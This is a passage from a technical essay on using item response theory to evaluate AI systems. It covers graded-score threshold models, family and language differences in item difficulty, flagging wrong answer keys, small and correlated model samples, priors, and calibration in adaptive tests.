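| 99% | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 99.9% | 1.38 | 0.51 |

Weighting every score equally can cause the opposite problem. For the 22 models in both MMLU sources, Takayama and Shimizu reported standard errors of 0.126 from probabilities and 0.502 from answers, so the probabilities carried about 16 times as much information as the answers. If the errors were independent, the most precise combination would give the probabilities 94% of the weight and have a standard error of about 0.122, compared with 0.175 under equal weighting. But that combination would nearly ignore the HELM answers, even where they disagreed systematically with the probabilities. An evaluator who combines formats should therefore refit the model without each format in turn and report how much the abilities change.

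### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

Tutz calls the thresholds model a distribution-free alternative for counts, meaning that the analyst doesn't have to choose a distribution for the scores, such as the Poisson, in advance. In the Rasch tradition, a similar phrase describes item comparisons that don't depend on the distribution of the respondents' abilities. Tutz (2024), in *Invariance of comparisons*, quotes Rasch's 1961 requirement that a comparison of two items "should be independent of which particular individuals were instrumental for the comparison". Rasch called this property specific objectivity.

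A model can assume a distribution for the scores without assuming one for the abilities, or the reverse. Rasch's Poisson model assumes that scores follow a Poisson distribution, but its total scores are sufficient statistics for ability, so one can compare items without assuming a distribution for abilities. The thresholds model leaves the distribution of the scores open, but the usual way of fitting it assumes that abilities are normally distributed.

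For continuous scores, we can work out exactly how much Tutz's kind of freedom allows. Recall that the transformed score is ability plus noise. With symmetric F and α = 1,

δ(Y) = θ + noise.

Ability shifts the transformed score up or down, and the distribution of the noise is the same for every respondent.

The difficulty function can reproduce any continuous distribution of scores, but only at one ability. Let G(y) be the share of scores at or below y among respondents of ability θ₀. If we set

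δ(y) = θ₀ − F⁻¹(1 − G(y))/α,

the model gives exactly that distribution at θ₀. Once we have also chosen F and α, the distribution at every other ability is fixed.

For example, suppose respondents of ability 0 are equally likely to get any score between 0% and 100%. With logistic F and α = 1, this requires δ(y) = log(y/(1 − y)). At ability 1, the chance of a score above 90% must then rise from 10% to 23%, and the chance of a score below 10% must fall from 10% to 4%. But if an agent's software crashes on 10% of runs regardless of the agent's ability, and a crash scores zero, the chance of a score below 10% can't fall to 4%. Changing the difficulty function to fit the scores at ability 1 would spoil the fit at ability 0.

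In practice, analysts often give up some of this freedom. An analyst who uses the lognormal model for completion times, for instance, has chosen a distribution. Only flexible functions such as splines come close to leaving the distribution unspecified.

Some analysts transform the scores and then fit a linear model. This gives the same parameter estimates, but the likelihoods are not comparable because the transformation changes the units of the density. On a set of ratings, Tutz and Jordan got a log-likelihood of −654 from the logarithmic model and +327 from the equivalent linear model for the logged ratings.

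### What the model still assumes

A thresholds model with completely free difficulty functions still makes five assumptions, and the usual estimation method adds a sixth.

- F has the same known shape for every item. Tutz and Jordan found that a skewed Gumbel curve fitted the answers about political fears better than a normal one (log-likelihoods of −1,752 and −1,802), while the normal curve fitted the mental rotation times better (−1,300 against −1,390). A test that mixed ratings with times would need a compromise. Nonparametric item response models avoid this by requiring only that higher ability never lowers the chance of success.
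- Higher ability shifts every threshold of an item by the same amount on the scale of F⁻¹. This is the parallel shift assumption, which the crashing agent violates.
- An item has one difficulty function for all respondents. If it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability, psychologists call this differential item functioning.
- One trait drives all the scores. Tutz and Jordan suggest that a model for correct answers and response times together would need separate traits for accuracy and speed.
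- Scores are independent once ability is known. Suppose an evaluator records both the number of attack steps completed and whether the attack succeeded. If both scores come from the same attempt, the second adds nothing to the first, yet the model counts it as new evidence.
- Abilities follow a normal distribution. This comes from marginal maximum likelihood rather than from the model itself. AI systems may instead form clusters, for instance by generation or developer. Takayama and Shimizu cite simulations that identify non-normal abilities, along with small numbers of models relative to items, as a challenge for reliable item response models of AI.

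Tutz and Jordan examined the third assumption by letting age and gender affect each of the five political fears separately. The fit improved significantly (a likelihood ratio statistic of 41.27 on 10 degrees of freedom), and they conclude that, viewed this way, all five items show differential item functioning. However, their model gives men and women the same average level of fear, so a general difference between the groups also appears as an effect on every item. Better evidence is that the effects varied across items, with an estimated gap between women and men of 0.64 for climate change but only 0.09 for nuclear energy.

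### Testing whether the gap between two respondents is constant

With logistic F and α = 1, several of these assumptions lead to a simple test. The log-odds that respondent p scores above y on item i are

log[P(Y_pi > y) / P(Y_pi ≤ y)] = θ_p − δ_i(y).

Subtracting the same expression for respondent q removes the difficulty and leaves θ_p − θ_q, so the gap in log-odds between the two respondents must be the same for every item and threshold, whatever the format. If one system leads another by 1 in the log-odds of passing a hacking task, it must also lead by 1 in the log-odds of finding more than ten vulnerabilities and of scoring above 70% on a rubric.

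The table shows how the test could fail, using made-up results for two systems that each attempted one graded item many times.

| Score | System P | System Q | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 95% | 80% | 1.56 |
| Above 1 | 60% | 35% | 1.02 |
| Above 2 | 30% | 20% | 0.54 |

P is much better than Q at avoiding a zero but only a little better at getting a high grade. If items differ in discrimination, the gap becomes α_i(θ_p − θ_q), which can vary between items but not between the thresholds of one item, so a different α would not help here. A different F might help a little. Under the Gompertz curve, another skewed alternative, the gaps on the F⁻¹ scale are more even, at 0.62, 0.75 and 0.47.

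The test needs many attempts. With 100 per system, the standard errors of the first and last gaps in the table are about 0.52 and 0.33, so the difference between the gaps could be due to chance. With 1,000 per system, the standard errors fall to 0.17 and 0.10, and the difference is clear.

Pooling different items to get more attempts doesn't work. Suppose two respondents with abilities 0 and 1 each take a set of Rasch items, half with difficulty −3 and half with difficulty 3. Their overall pass rates are 50% and 55%, a gap of 0.20 in log-odds instead of the true gap of 1. One has to calculate the gap for each item before combining the results.

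### How far invariance reaches beyond Rasch models

Many psychometricians treat invariant comparisons as a special feature of Rasch models. Tutz shows that, at the level of the true probabilities, they are not. If all items have the same discrimination (set to 1), any strictly increasing F gives

F⁻¹(P(Y_pi = 1)) − F⁻¹(P(Y_pj = 1)) = δ_j − δ_i

for every respondent p. The normal-ogive model therefore has invariant comparisons too. So does the graded response model, where the same subtraction works for any pair of thresholds.

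Estimation is harder because we observe passes and fails, not probabilities, and F⁻¹ is infinite at 0 and 1. The Rasch model avoids this difficulty. For any respondent, the odds of passing only item i rather than only item j are

e^(θ − δ_i) / e^(θ − δ_j) = e^(δ_j − δ_i),

so the ability cancels. If 60 respondents pass only item 1 and 20 pass only item 2, we estimate that item 2 is harder by log 3, or 1.10, and we need no assumption about the respondents' abilities. Conditional maximum likelihood extends this idea to all items at once by comparing response patterns that have the same total score.

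When F is normal, the ability does not cancel. If two items have difficulties 0 and 1, the odds of passing only the easier one rather than only the harder one are 5.3 to 1 for a respondent of ability 0 and 17.2 to 1 for a respondent of ability 3. The same counts therefore imply different gaps in difficulty, depending on the respondents' abilities.

Tutz proposes an estimator that works with any F. It replaces each fail with a small number γ and each pass with 1 − γ, so that F⁻¹ stays finite. The estimated difference between two items is then

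δ_j − δ_i ≈ c · (n_10 − n_01) / (n_10 + n_01),

where n_10 respondents passed only item i, n_01 passed only item j, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The final version averages such comparisons over all items. Tutz chooses the c that makes the model fit best, and this step does use estimates of the respondents' abilities.

In simulations with normal, logistic and skewed response functions, the estimates came fairly close to the true difficulties, but the formula is only an approximation. Under the Rasch model, true differences of 1 and 3 give average fractions of 0.46 and 0.91, so the second difference looks about twice as large as the first rather than three times, whatever the value of c. Averaging over items reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it in general. Tutz says that much better estimators might exist.

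When ability drops out of the formula, the choice of respondents still affects how accurate the estimates are. Tutz simulated Rasch items with difficulties between −1.5 and 1.5. In one condition the abilities followed a standard normal distribution, and in another they were skewed, with a mean of 3.25. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimated difficulties. "Pairwise conditional" is the two-item method above, and "separation" is Tutz's estimator.

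| Respondents | Mean ability | Conditional | Pairwise conditional | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0.257 | 0.290 | 0.298 |
| 80 | 3.25 | 0.369 | 0.452 | 0.368 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.196 |
| 200 | 3.25 | 0.213 | 0.231 | 0.224 |

All three methods did worse with the stronger respondents, because a respondent that passes every item provides no information about which item is harder. The conditional estimates were about 44% less accurate with 80 stronger respondents than with 80 average ones. Recent AI systems that pass nearly everything on an old benchmark would cause the same problem, even if the Rasch model held exactly.

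## Whether an item has one difficulty for all AI systems

Comparing respondents that took different items only works if each item is equally hard for all respondents of the same ability. The thresholds model can describe differential item functioning, where an item breaks this rule for some group, with an extra term for each pair of item and group:

P(Y > y) = F(α(θ − δ(y) − γ)),

where γ is how much harder the item is for that group. The judge severity λ entered the equation in the same place, but λ was the same for every item a judge graded, whereas each item has its own γ.

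Scores alone can't determine these terms. Suppose two families of AI models take three Rasch items, and family A's log-odds of passing are higher than family B's by 1, 1 and 2.5. At least three explanations fit these differences equally well.

| Assumption | Ability gap | Items 1 and 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 are equally hard for both families | 1 | no difference | 1.5 easier for A |
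| Item 3 is equally hard for both families | 2.5 | 1.5 harder for A | no difference |
| The differences average zero | 1.5 | 0.5 harder for A | 1 easier for A |

Psychometricians choose between them using anchor items, which they assume are equally hard for both groups. The anchors give the ability gap, and any other item with a different gap shows differential item functioning. If nobody knows which items are fair, a common method starts with all of them, drops those with the largest differences, and re-estimates the gap from the rest. This works when most items are fair, but if most favour family A by the same amount, the method counts that advantage as part of the ability gap.

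### Differences between model families

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for differences in item difficulty among five families of open-weight models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks. They first estimated the models' abilities without using the family labels. They allowed for multiple kinds of ability and chose how many by predicting held-out answers; the chosen number ranged from 8 to 128. They then estimated how much easier or harder each item was for each family.

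Zheng and Yang split the models into two halves, keeping each uploader's models in the same half. The estimates from the two halves had correlations between 0.31 and 0.59, so the differences were not just noise.

They then rescored the models on the half of the items with the smallest family differences, keeping the same mix of topics and easiness. The table shows the share of model pairs that changed order, among pairs from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point. It also shows the typical share when the same number of items was chosen at random with the same mix.

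| Benchmark | Items with small family differences | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a lead of under one point had close to even odds of reversing when the items changed. But across all pairs of models from different families, including those with large score gaps, only 2.5% to 4.2% changed order.

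Family differences don't explain all of the reversals. Near-tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often than with random items, on every benchmark except WinoGrande. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. Zheng and Yang also had two language models compare 250 items that showed large family differences with 250 similar items that didn't, and found no confirmed difference in content. An evaluator therefore can't yet avoid the problem by writing a different kind of question.

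### Translated items

Translation gives a more direct test, because the same AI models can answer the same question in several languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fitted a separate item response model for each language, using answers from 102 AI models to MGSM (250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and from 103 AI models to 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages.

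With the two-parameter model, item difficulties in two languages had an average rank correlation of 0.479 on MGSM and 0.466 on Global MMLU. For discriminations, the average was only about 0.10 on both, which is too low for estimation noise to explain. When the paper split the models into two halves and refitted MGSM within one language, the two sets of discriminations correlated at 0.61. That implies a reliability of about 0.76 for the full sample, so correcting for noise would only raise 0.10 to about 0.13. The paper doesn't report this check for difficulties, so noise may explain more of the disagreement between difficulties in different languages.

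The paper also compared the difficulty of individual items with that of their English versions. It used the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors. Of the remaining items, 48.3% on MGSM and 31.8% on Global MMLU had a significantly different difficulty. The average absolute shift was 1.14 on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. A shift of 1.14 changes a 50% chance of passing to 24% or 76%. With 100 models, noise alone would produce an average shift of about 0.25 for an item of medium difficulty, so most of the effect on MGSM is probably real. On Global MMLU, 69% of items shifted in Swahili, the largest share of any language, compared with 21% in Spanish.

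The exact percentages are less reliable, because the paper chose the anchors from the same scores it then tested, and its standard errors assume that the models are independent. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so different translations may be hard for frontier models.

### Items that favour particular models

Tests for differential item functioning need the groups in advance. A latent space model instead places respondents and items on a map and estimates their positions from the scores:

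log-odds of passing = θ − δ − (distance between respondent and item).

If two respondents have equal ability, and an item is at distance 1 from the first and 3 from the second, the first respondent's log-odds of passing are 2 higher. Items near each other on the map favour the same respondents.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, fitted this model to the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard items. Items on the map often grouped by their correct answer. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 questions with the answer "Yes" and 128 with the answer "No". BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their totals are almost equal, so a Rasch model would give them nearly the same ability on this task and predict that each had roughly an even chance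 on a typical question, even though their success depended entirely on whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No".

How the evaluator reads an answer affects this pattern. In a separate experiment with 17 models, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and scored multiple-choice questions in two ways, by the probability of the option's letter and by the probability of its full text. Items grouped more strongly by correct answer when scored by letter. The increase was 0.06 (interval 0.04 to 0.09) on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect grouping.

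Luo and colleagues estimated each model's tendency to do well on items with particular correct answers, and found that leaving it out of the scores can move a model hundreds of places in a ranking. A Phi model moved from 396th to 814th and a DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The two had similar numbers of correct answers, 3,253 and 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. The median model moved 61 places.

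The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. In the 17-model experiment, the letter-scored ranking correlated at 0.980 with the text-scored ranking before the adjustment and at 0.882 after it. An evaluator has to decide whether a habit of answering "Yes" is part of the ability being measured, and it probably is if the system will answer yes-or-no questions in use.

### Items with wrong answer keys

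For some items no difficulty makes sense because the answer key is wrong, and stronger models then "pass" less often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such items using 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They used a model with four parameters per item:

P(match the key) = c + (d − c) · F(α(θ − δ)),

where c is the chance for a very weak model and d the chance for a very strong one. For each item they compared the best fit with d = 1 and the best fit with d = 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fitted better.

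This flagged 874 items. In one, from a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, two people each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The correct answer, 240 apples, isn't among the options, and the answer key gives 150. Other errors came from automatic labelling rules, such as one that rated a one-sentence summary as better than a full answer to the question.

Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4's verdicts as the standard because nobody had checked all 20,986 items by hand. GPT-5.4 judged the key wrong in 95% of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those where it found both answers defensible. It found either a wrong key or no single best answer in 81% of all 874 flagged items and in 3% of the unflagged ones. There were over 18,000 unflagged items, so the method missed roughly 550 faulty or ambiguous items, about two in five of the total.

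Land and Bikel acknowledge a weakness in these error rates. The method flags items on which strong models disagree with the answer key, and GPT-5.4, which reads other strong models' arguments, is itself a strong model. Removing it from the 114 models barely changed how the items ranked by suspicion, but a mistake shared by all strong models would still look like a wrong key. This may have happened with the six questions the method flagged among the 165 in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions. Land and Bikel suspect that weak models guessed on these six while strong models agreed on a plausible wrong option.

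Much simpler methods do almost as well. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differed from the answer key was correct for 91.5% of the top 200 items, against 95% for the more complex method. Its advantage also depends on having many models. With 15 models the two methods were about equal (85% of the top 100), and with seven the simpler one was slightly better (75% against 71%).

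An item with a wrong answer key can also look easy for only one system. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score answers in place of human raters, matched 78% of the flagged keys on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on those labels.

### Problems that need the same trick

A group of items can also favour certain models because the items all need the same trick. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* describes this in a task where models write formal proofs. Problems from the same family often share a hidden structure, so they violate local independence, as two coding tasks that need the same library do. The shared structure can also cause differential item functioning. If one group of models knows how to handle counting problems, every counting problem is easier for that group than for other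 models of the same overall ability.

The paper fits a separate item response model to each problem family in this task. That makes the assumptions more plausible, but it puts the abilities from different fits on different scales. In a related task, where AI systems check proofs instead of writing them, the problem family matters much less than the length of the proof and the size of the formulas, and a single item response model for all items is easier to defend.

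### How many respondents a set of AI models is worth

School tests usually have many more respondents than items, while AI benchmarks often have many more items than models. The proof benchmark has 24 models and up to several hundred items per task, which leaves only 24 pass-or-fail results for estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination.

The table shows how this affects the standard error of a difficulty. It assumes a Rasch item and known abilities that follow a standard normal distribution, so real standard errors would be somewhat larger.

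| Respondents | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 100 in ten related families | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 100 independent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 independent | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The second row uses the same formula as for judges with correlated errors. Suppose each family has ten models, and the part of their answers that ability doesn't explain correlates at 0.3 within the family. Ten such models are then worth 2.7 independent ones, so the hundred are worth 27. Related models tend to share training data and base models, so if one fails an item for some reason other than low ability, the others probably fail it for the same reason.

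Even counting the families is hard. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) has 285 models from 170 families, but it puts a fine-tuned model in a different family from the model it was built on, so Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct count as two families. Land and Bikel left out near-copies, so that no two models' right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more, and they still put the effective number of respondents below 114.

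Testing more models from the same few developers also doesn't show how hard an item will be for a new kind of model. Takayama and Shimizu point out that a larger set of language models isn't necessarily representative, because nobody draws the models at random from a fixed population.

Graded items need even more respondents. If 24 respondents are spread evenly over five grades, only about five get the top grade, and the highest threshold depends on those five. With eleven grades, on average one grade will go unused. If it is a middle grade, the best fit puts the thresholds on either side of it at the same point, which gives that grade a probability of zero. A difficulty function with a fixed shape, such as the logarithm, avoids this. A separate difficulty function for each of five families would leave about five models per function, too few to fit anything more flexible than a constant shift.

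### What priors can repair

If every model fails an item, the item's best-fitting difficulty is infinite. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes this problem for items that are too hard or too easy to separate the models. The problem is common with 24 models. For example, there is about an 18% chance that all 24 fail a Rasch item of difficulty 3.

A prior, which is an assumption about plausible values made before seeing the scores, keeps the estimate finite. The proof benchmark uses normal priors for abilities, difficulties and the logarithms of the discriminations. But when the data contain little information, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. If all 24 respondents fail a Rasch item, a normal prior centred at 0 gives a difficulty of about 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1 and about 3.7 with a standard deviation of 2. Neither number is a measured difficulty, so when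 the aim is to report difficulties, it is more honest to drop such items, as the proof benchmark does.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* shows how much the estimation method can matter. It fitted the two-parameter model to the same answers with two methods, and the resulting discriminations had an average correlation of only 0.13 because the prior overwhelmed the data in one method. But the Rasch model's difficulties from the two methods correlated at 0.93.

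Priors can therefore reduce noise, keep discriminations from becoming extreme and smooth a difficulty function. They can't make related models independent, correct a wrong key or show whether a gap between two families comes from ability or from the items. A prior that pulls every γ towards zero selects the explanation in the first table with the smallest differences, which need not be the true one.

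### Prompts, tools and budgets

A language model may do better with a different prompt, a web search tool or more time to reason. An analyst can treat these conditions as part of the respondent, so that one model with and without search is two respondents, which can differ in ability, while each question keeps one difficulty. The analyst can also treat them as part of the item, so that the model keeps one ability and each question becomes two items, which can differ in difficulty.

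Suppose half of a test's items are arithmetic, and a calculator raises the log-odds of passing by 3 on those items and by 0 on the rest. If the calculator counts as part of the respondent, the respondent's estimated ability rises by roughly 1.5, so the model underestimates its results on arithmetic and overestimates them elsewhere. If the calculator counts as part of the item, the model can fit both kinds of item, but it needs twice as many item parameters, and some respondents must take the test both with and without the calculator to put the two sets of difficulties on the same scale.

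Treating the setup as part of the respondent is the better default for comparing complete systems, because people use a system together with its tools. If a tool or budget helps much more on some items than on others, giving those items their own γ for that tool or budget takes far fewer parameters than doubling every item.

Multilingual studies differ on whether to let a question's difficulty vary by language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* gives each question a separate difficulty in each language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, instead assume that translation does not change a question's difficulty, and give each model a separate ability for each language and type of question. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages to find out whether models know more about a local culture when asked in the local language.

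On questions unrelated to culture, models did better in English than in the local language, by 0.79 on average. On questions about local culture, English's lead was smaller or even reversed. Zhang and colleagues subtract English's lead on the cultural questions from its lead on the others and call the result a knowledge advantage for the local language. This advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language, and its averages for languages with different amounts of available text ranged from 0.68 to 0.95.

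This result depends heavily on the assumption about translation. The cultural questions were written in the local language and machine-translated into English, while the general questions were translated from English into the local language. If translation makes a question harder by c, it lowers the local language's score on the general questions and the English score on the cultural ones. Together, these effects increase the apparent knowledge advantage by 2c. A c between about 0.35 and 0.5 would entirely explain the averages, and that is not large compared with the average shift of over 1 for individual items in the cross-lingual study. However, native speakers checked the English translations and removed poor ones, so the true c may well be smaller.

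### When a ranking is enough

One defense of these models is that moderate violations of the assumptions often leave rankings largely unchanged. Kang cites a textbook for this claim but does not test it. Zheng and Yang's results give it some support, since the order of most AI models barely changed. In one proof task, the order by estimated ability also matched the order by accuracy, except that it separated two AI models with equal accuracy.

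But that agreement is weak evidence that the difficulties are correct. When all respondents take all items, the ranking depends almost entirely on their total scores, so the difficulties could be badly wrong without changing it. The difficulties matter when respondents take different items, or when someone wants to interpret a particular score on a particular item.

When item difficulties differ between two families of AI systems, the resulting errors partly cancel out if they vary from item to item. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 across Rasch items and average zero. With 100 randomly chosen items of similar difficulty, the differences shift the estimated gap between the families by about 0.05, and with 20 items by about 0.11. But if all the chosen items favour one family by 0.5, the error stays at 0.5 no matter how many items there are.

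Discriminations are riskier to rely on than difficulties. The cross-lingual study fitted item response models to 80% of the AI systems and used them to choose the most informative half of each set of Global MMLU questions. It then compared the remaining systems' accuracy on that half with their accuracy on the full set. The median rank correlation was 1.00 with the Rasch model, 0.83 with the two-parameter model, 0.69 with a three-parameter model that also allows for guessing, and about 0.70 with a random half. These figures are rough because each comparison included only about 20 systems, but they suggest that a simpler model is safer for choosing items when there are about a hundred related respondents.

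A ranking from an ordinary benchmark is good enough to separate clearly different systems that have all taken the same items, but not to order systems that nearly tie or to assume that an item's difficulty will hold for a new family of models.

### What graded scores would add

Nearly all of this evidence comes from right-or-wrong answers, which can hide differences that depend on the score threshold. Suppose avoiding a zero on a coding task is 0.8 easier for one family than for another of equal ability, but getting full marks is 0.8 harder. A pass mark in the middle might show no difference. With graded scores, one can estimate a separate γ for each threshold and see both differences.

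Grades also make the difference easier to detect if it is the same at every threshold. In the earlier example of an item graded from 0 to 4, a single pass mark gave about three quarters as much information as the five grades. The same ratio applies to estimating a shift in the whole difficulty function, so graded scores would need about a quarter fewer respondents for the same precision.

Grades usually come from a judge, and a judge may give higher grades to answers written in one model family's style. If it does so only on open-ended questions, those questions will look easier for that family, just as they would if the family were really better at them.

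## Items chosen during the test

An adaptive test gives stronger respondents harder items, so two AI systems may finish it with few items in common. Their percentages of correct answers can't be compared, because the test moves each system towards items that the system passes about half the time. Comparing the systems therefore depends entirely on the item difficulties.

Suppose a bank holds many Rasch items at every half unit of difficulty, and the program starts from a standard normal prior for ability. Its first ability estimate is 0, so it gives an item of difficulty 0. After each score, it updates the estimate and picks the item with the most information there, which for Rasch items is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.

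| Step | Item difficulty | Score | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | pass | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | pass | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | fail | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | pass | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The standard error falls slowly as items are added. Reaching 0.3 takes about 41 items even if every item matches the respondent's ability exactly, and 97 if every item is two units too easy or too hard.

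Hofmann and colleagues always give the language model the most informative item next, and stop after a fixed number of items. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) pick at random from the five most informative items, and stop when the standard error falls below a limit.

### Why the selection drops out of the scoring

A respondent sees a hard item only because it did well on earlier ones, so it may seem that the analysis should correct for this. It doesn't need to. Write s(jₜ) for the probability that the program picks item jₜ at step t, given the items and scores so far. The probability of the whole record is

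P(record | θ) = ∏ₜ s(jₜ) · P(yₜ | θ, jₜ).

The program chooses each item using only the earlier scores, so s(jₜ) contains no θ. The selection terms therefore multiply the likelihood by a constant, and the best-fitting ability is the same as if the items had been fixed in advance. The respondent in the table would also get an estimate of 0.75 from a fixed test with the same four items and scores. Choosing at random among five items doesn't change the estimate, since each has probability 1/5 at every ability. A rule that stops the test at a certain precision doesn't change it either, because the decision to stop depends on the same recorded scores.

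The format of the scores makes no difference either, because s(jₜ) contains no θ whether P(yₜ | θ, jₜ) is a probability or a density. A program could therefore choose a coding task based on a rubric percentage and a vulnerability count.

The argument requires the record to include every score that influenced the selection. Suppose an evaluator reruns an item after each fail and records only the second result. A respondent whose ability equals the item's difficulty then has a 75% chance of a recorded pass instead of 50%, so its estimated ability will be about 1.1 too high. Recording both attempts would fix this. Skipped items are harder to correct for, because if an AI agent declines the tasks it predicts it will fail, whether a score is missing depends on what that score would have been.

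The statistician Donald Rubin stated the general condition in 1976. An analyst may ignore how data came to be missing if the chance that a value is missing depends only on the observed data and the parameters of the selection rule are unrelated to those of the model. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, applied this theory to adaptive tests, omitted answers and time limits.

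The usual formula for the standard error, one over the square root of the total information, was derived for tests whose items don't depend on the scores. It doesn't automatically apply to adaptive tests, even when the likelihood is correct. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Lee and Li, 2026) proves that it does apply to long adaptive tests of pass/fail items with known parameters. The proof covers tests of one or several abilities, and tests that use each item at most once.

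### Where calibration goes wrong

AI evaluators rarely know the item parameters exactly, but they can improve their estimates with scores from adaptive tests by using marginal maximum likelihood. *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs* (Eggen and Verhelst, 2011) shows that adaptive selection only multiplies each respondent's part of the likelihood by a factor for how the items were selected. This factor contains neither the ability θ nor the item parameters, so it stays outside the integral over ability and the analyst can ignore it.

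That changes if the analyst discards the earlier scores. Suppose respondents that pass a single Rasch item of difficulty 0 get a hard set of items, the others get an easy set, and the analyst then deletes that first score. The probability of getting the hard set is F(θ), which depends on ability, so it belongs inside the integral. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, respondents with the hard set have an average ability of about 0.41 and the others about −0.41. An analyst who assumes the same distribution for both groups, and has no shared items to correct the mistake, will estimate the hard items as about 0.4 too easy and the easy items as about 0.4 too hard. A benchmark that keeps only the items earlier models failed, without those models' scores, is similarly missing the data that determined the selection.

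Eggen and Verhelst measured the size of such an error in a simulation. A group of 1,000 with average ability −1 took six easier items, and a group of 1,000 with average ability 1 took six harder ones. Three items appeared in both sets. When the model assumed one ability distribution for everyone, an item with a true difficulty of −2 was estimated at −1.52, and an item with a true difficulty of 2 was estimated at 1.48. When it assumed a separate distribution for each group, the estimates were −1.98 and 2.00.

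In that simulation the groups were known before the test, as when an evaluator gives larger language models harder items. Separate ability distributions are appropriate in that case, but not when earlier scores determined who got which items, according to *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection* (Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, 2024). In the example with one routing item, everyone in the hard group had passed that item and everyone in the easy group had failed it. A model with separate groups would have to fit pass rates of 100% and 0% for respondents of equal ability. The analyst should instead keep all the scores and fit one distribution. If an evaluator picks the starting items by language model size and then adapts the test to the scores, the ability distribution should depend on size but not on the later route.

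Conditional estimation, the Rasch method that needs no assumption about abilities, fails even with a complete record. For two items, it compares how many respondents passed only the first with how many passed only the second. If the test gives item 2 only to respondents that passed item 1, nobody can pass only item 2, so the method estimates item 2 as infinitely harder, whatever its true difficulty. The total score is sufficient for ability once the set of items is fixed, but here the score on item 1 determines whether item 2 is given.

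*Conditional Statistical Inference with Multistage Testing Designs* (Zwitser and Maris, 2013) corrects the method for tests that adapt in blocks of items by counting only the score patterns that the routing rule allows. In the two-item example, this leaves no patterns to compare, because a respondent that took both items and passed only one must have passed the first. Blocks of several items leave more patterns to compare, so the correction suits them better than a test that adapts after every item. Zwitser and Maris also suggest that simple models could fit better in adaptive designs, because respondents may guess and slip less when the items match their ability.

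Graded items bring another problem, because an adaptive test gives each item mostly to respondents with abilities near where the item is most informative. Take an item whose four thresholds have difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 4. It is most informative near ability 0, so most of its respondents will have abilities near 0, where the chance of the top grade is only 1.8%. With 50 such respondents, there is a 40% chance that none gets the top grade, and the best-fitting value of the last threshold is then infinite. The responses may be enough to measure those 50 respondents well but provide almost no information about how hard it is to get full marks.

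The pass/fail version of this problem already affects AI benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues note that items no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that beats every calibration model will quickly reach those items, and the program has no way to rank them by difficulty. They recommend regular recalibration with newer models.

Estimated discriminations cause a subtler error. Information grows with α², so the program tends to choose items whose discriminations are overestimated by chance. Suppose 1,000 items all have a true discrimination of 1 and the estimates have a standard error of 0.3. The 20 highest estimates will average about 1.73, which makes these items appear three times as informative as they are. If all 20 are matched to the respondent's ability, a test made of them would report a standard error of 0.26, but an unbiased estimate from these items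 can't have a standard error below 0.45. The inflated discriminations also pull ability estimates towards the item difficulties. If all 20 items have the same difficulty and the respondent's ability is one unit above it, the estimate will typically be only 0.58 units above it.

The simplest protection is again the Rasch model, which gives all items the same discrimination. A compromise is to estimate each item's discrimination but shrink the estimates towards a common value.

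### Results on right-or-wrong benchmarks

Hofmann and colleagues tested their method, Fluid Benchmarking, on six language models, using 61 to 94 training checkpoints from each. They compared it with two simpler methods that choose items at random. One reports accuracy, and the other estimates ability with the same item response model as Fluid Benchmarking. The comparison therefore separates the benefit of the item response model from the benefit of choosing items adaptively.

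The rank distance in the table measures how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The variation measures how much a model's results fluctuate between training checkpoints, relative to its overall improvement. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 500 items |
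|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
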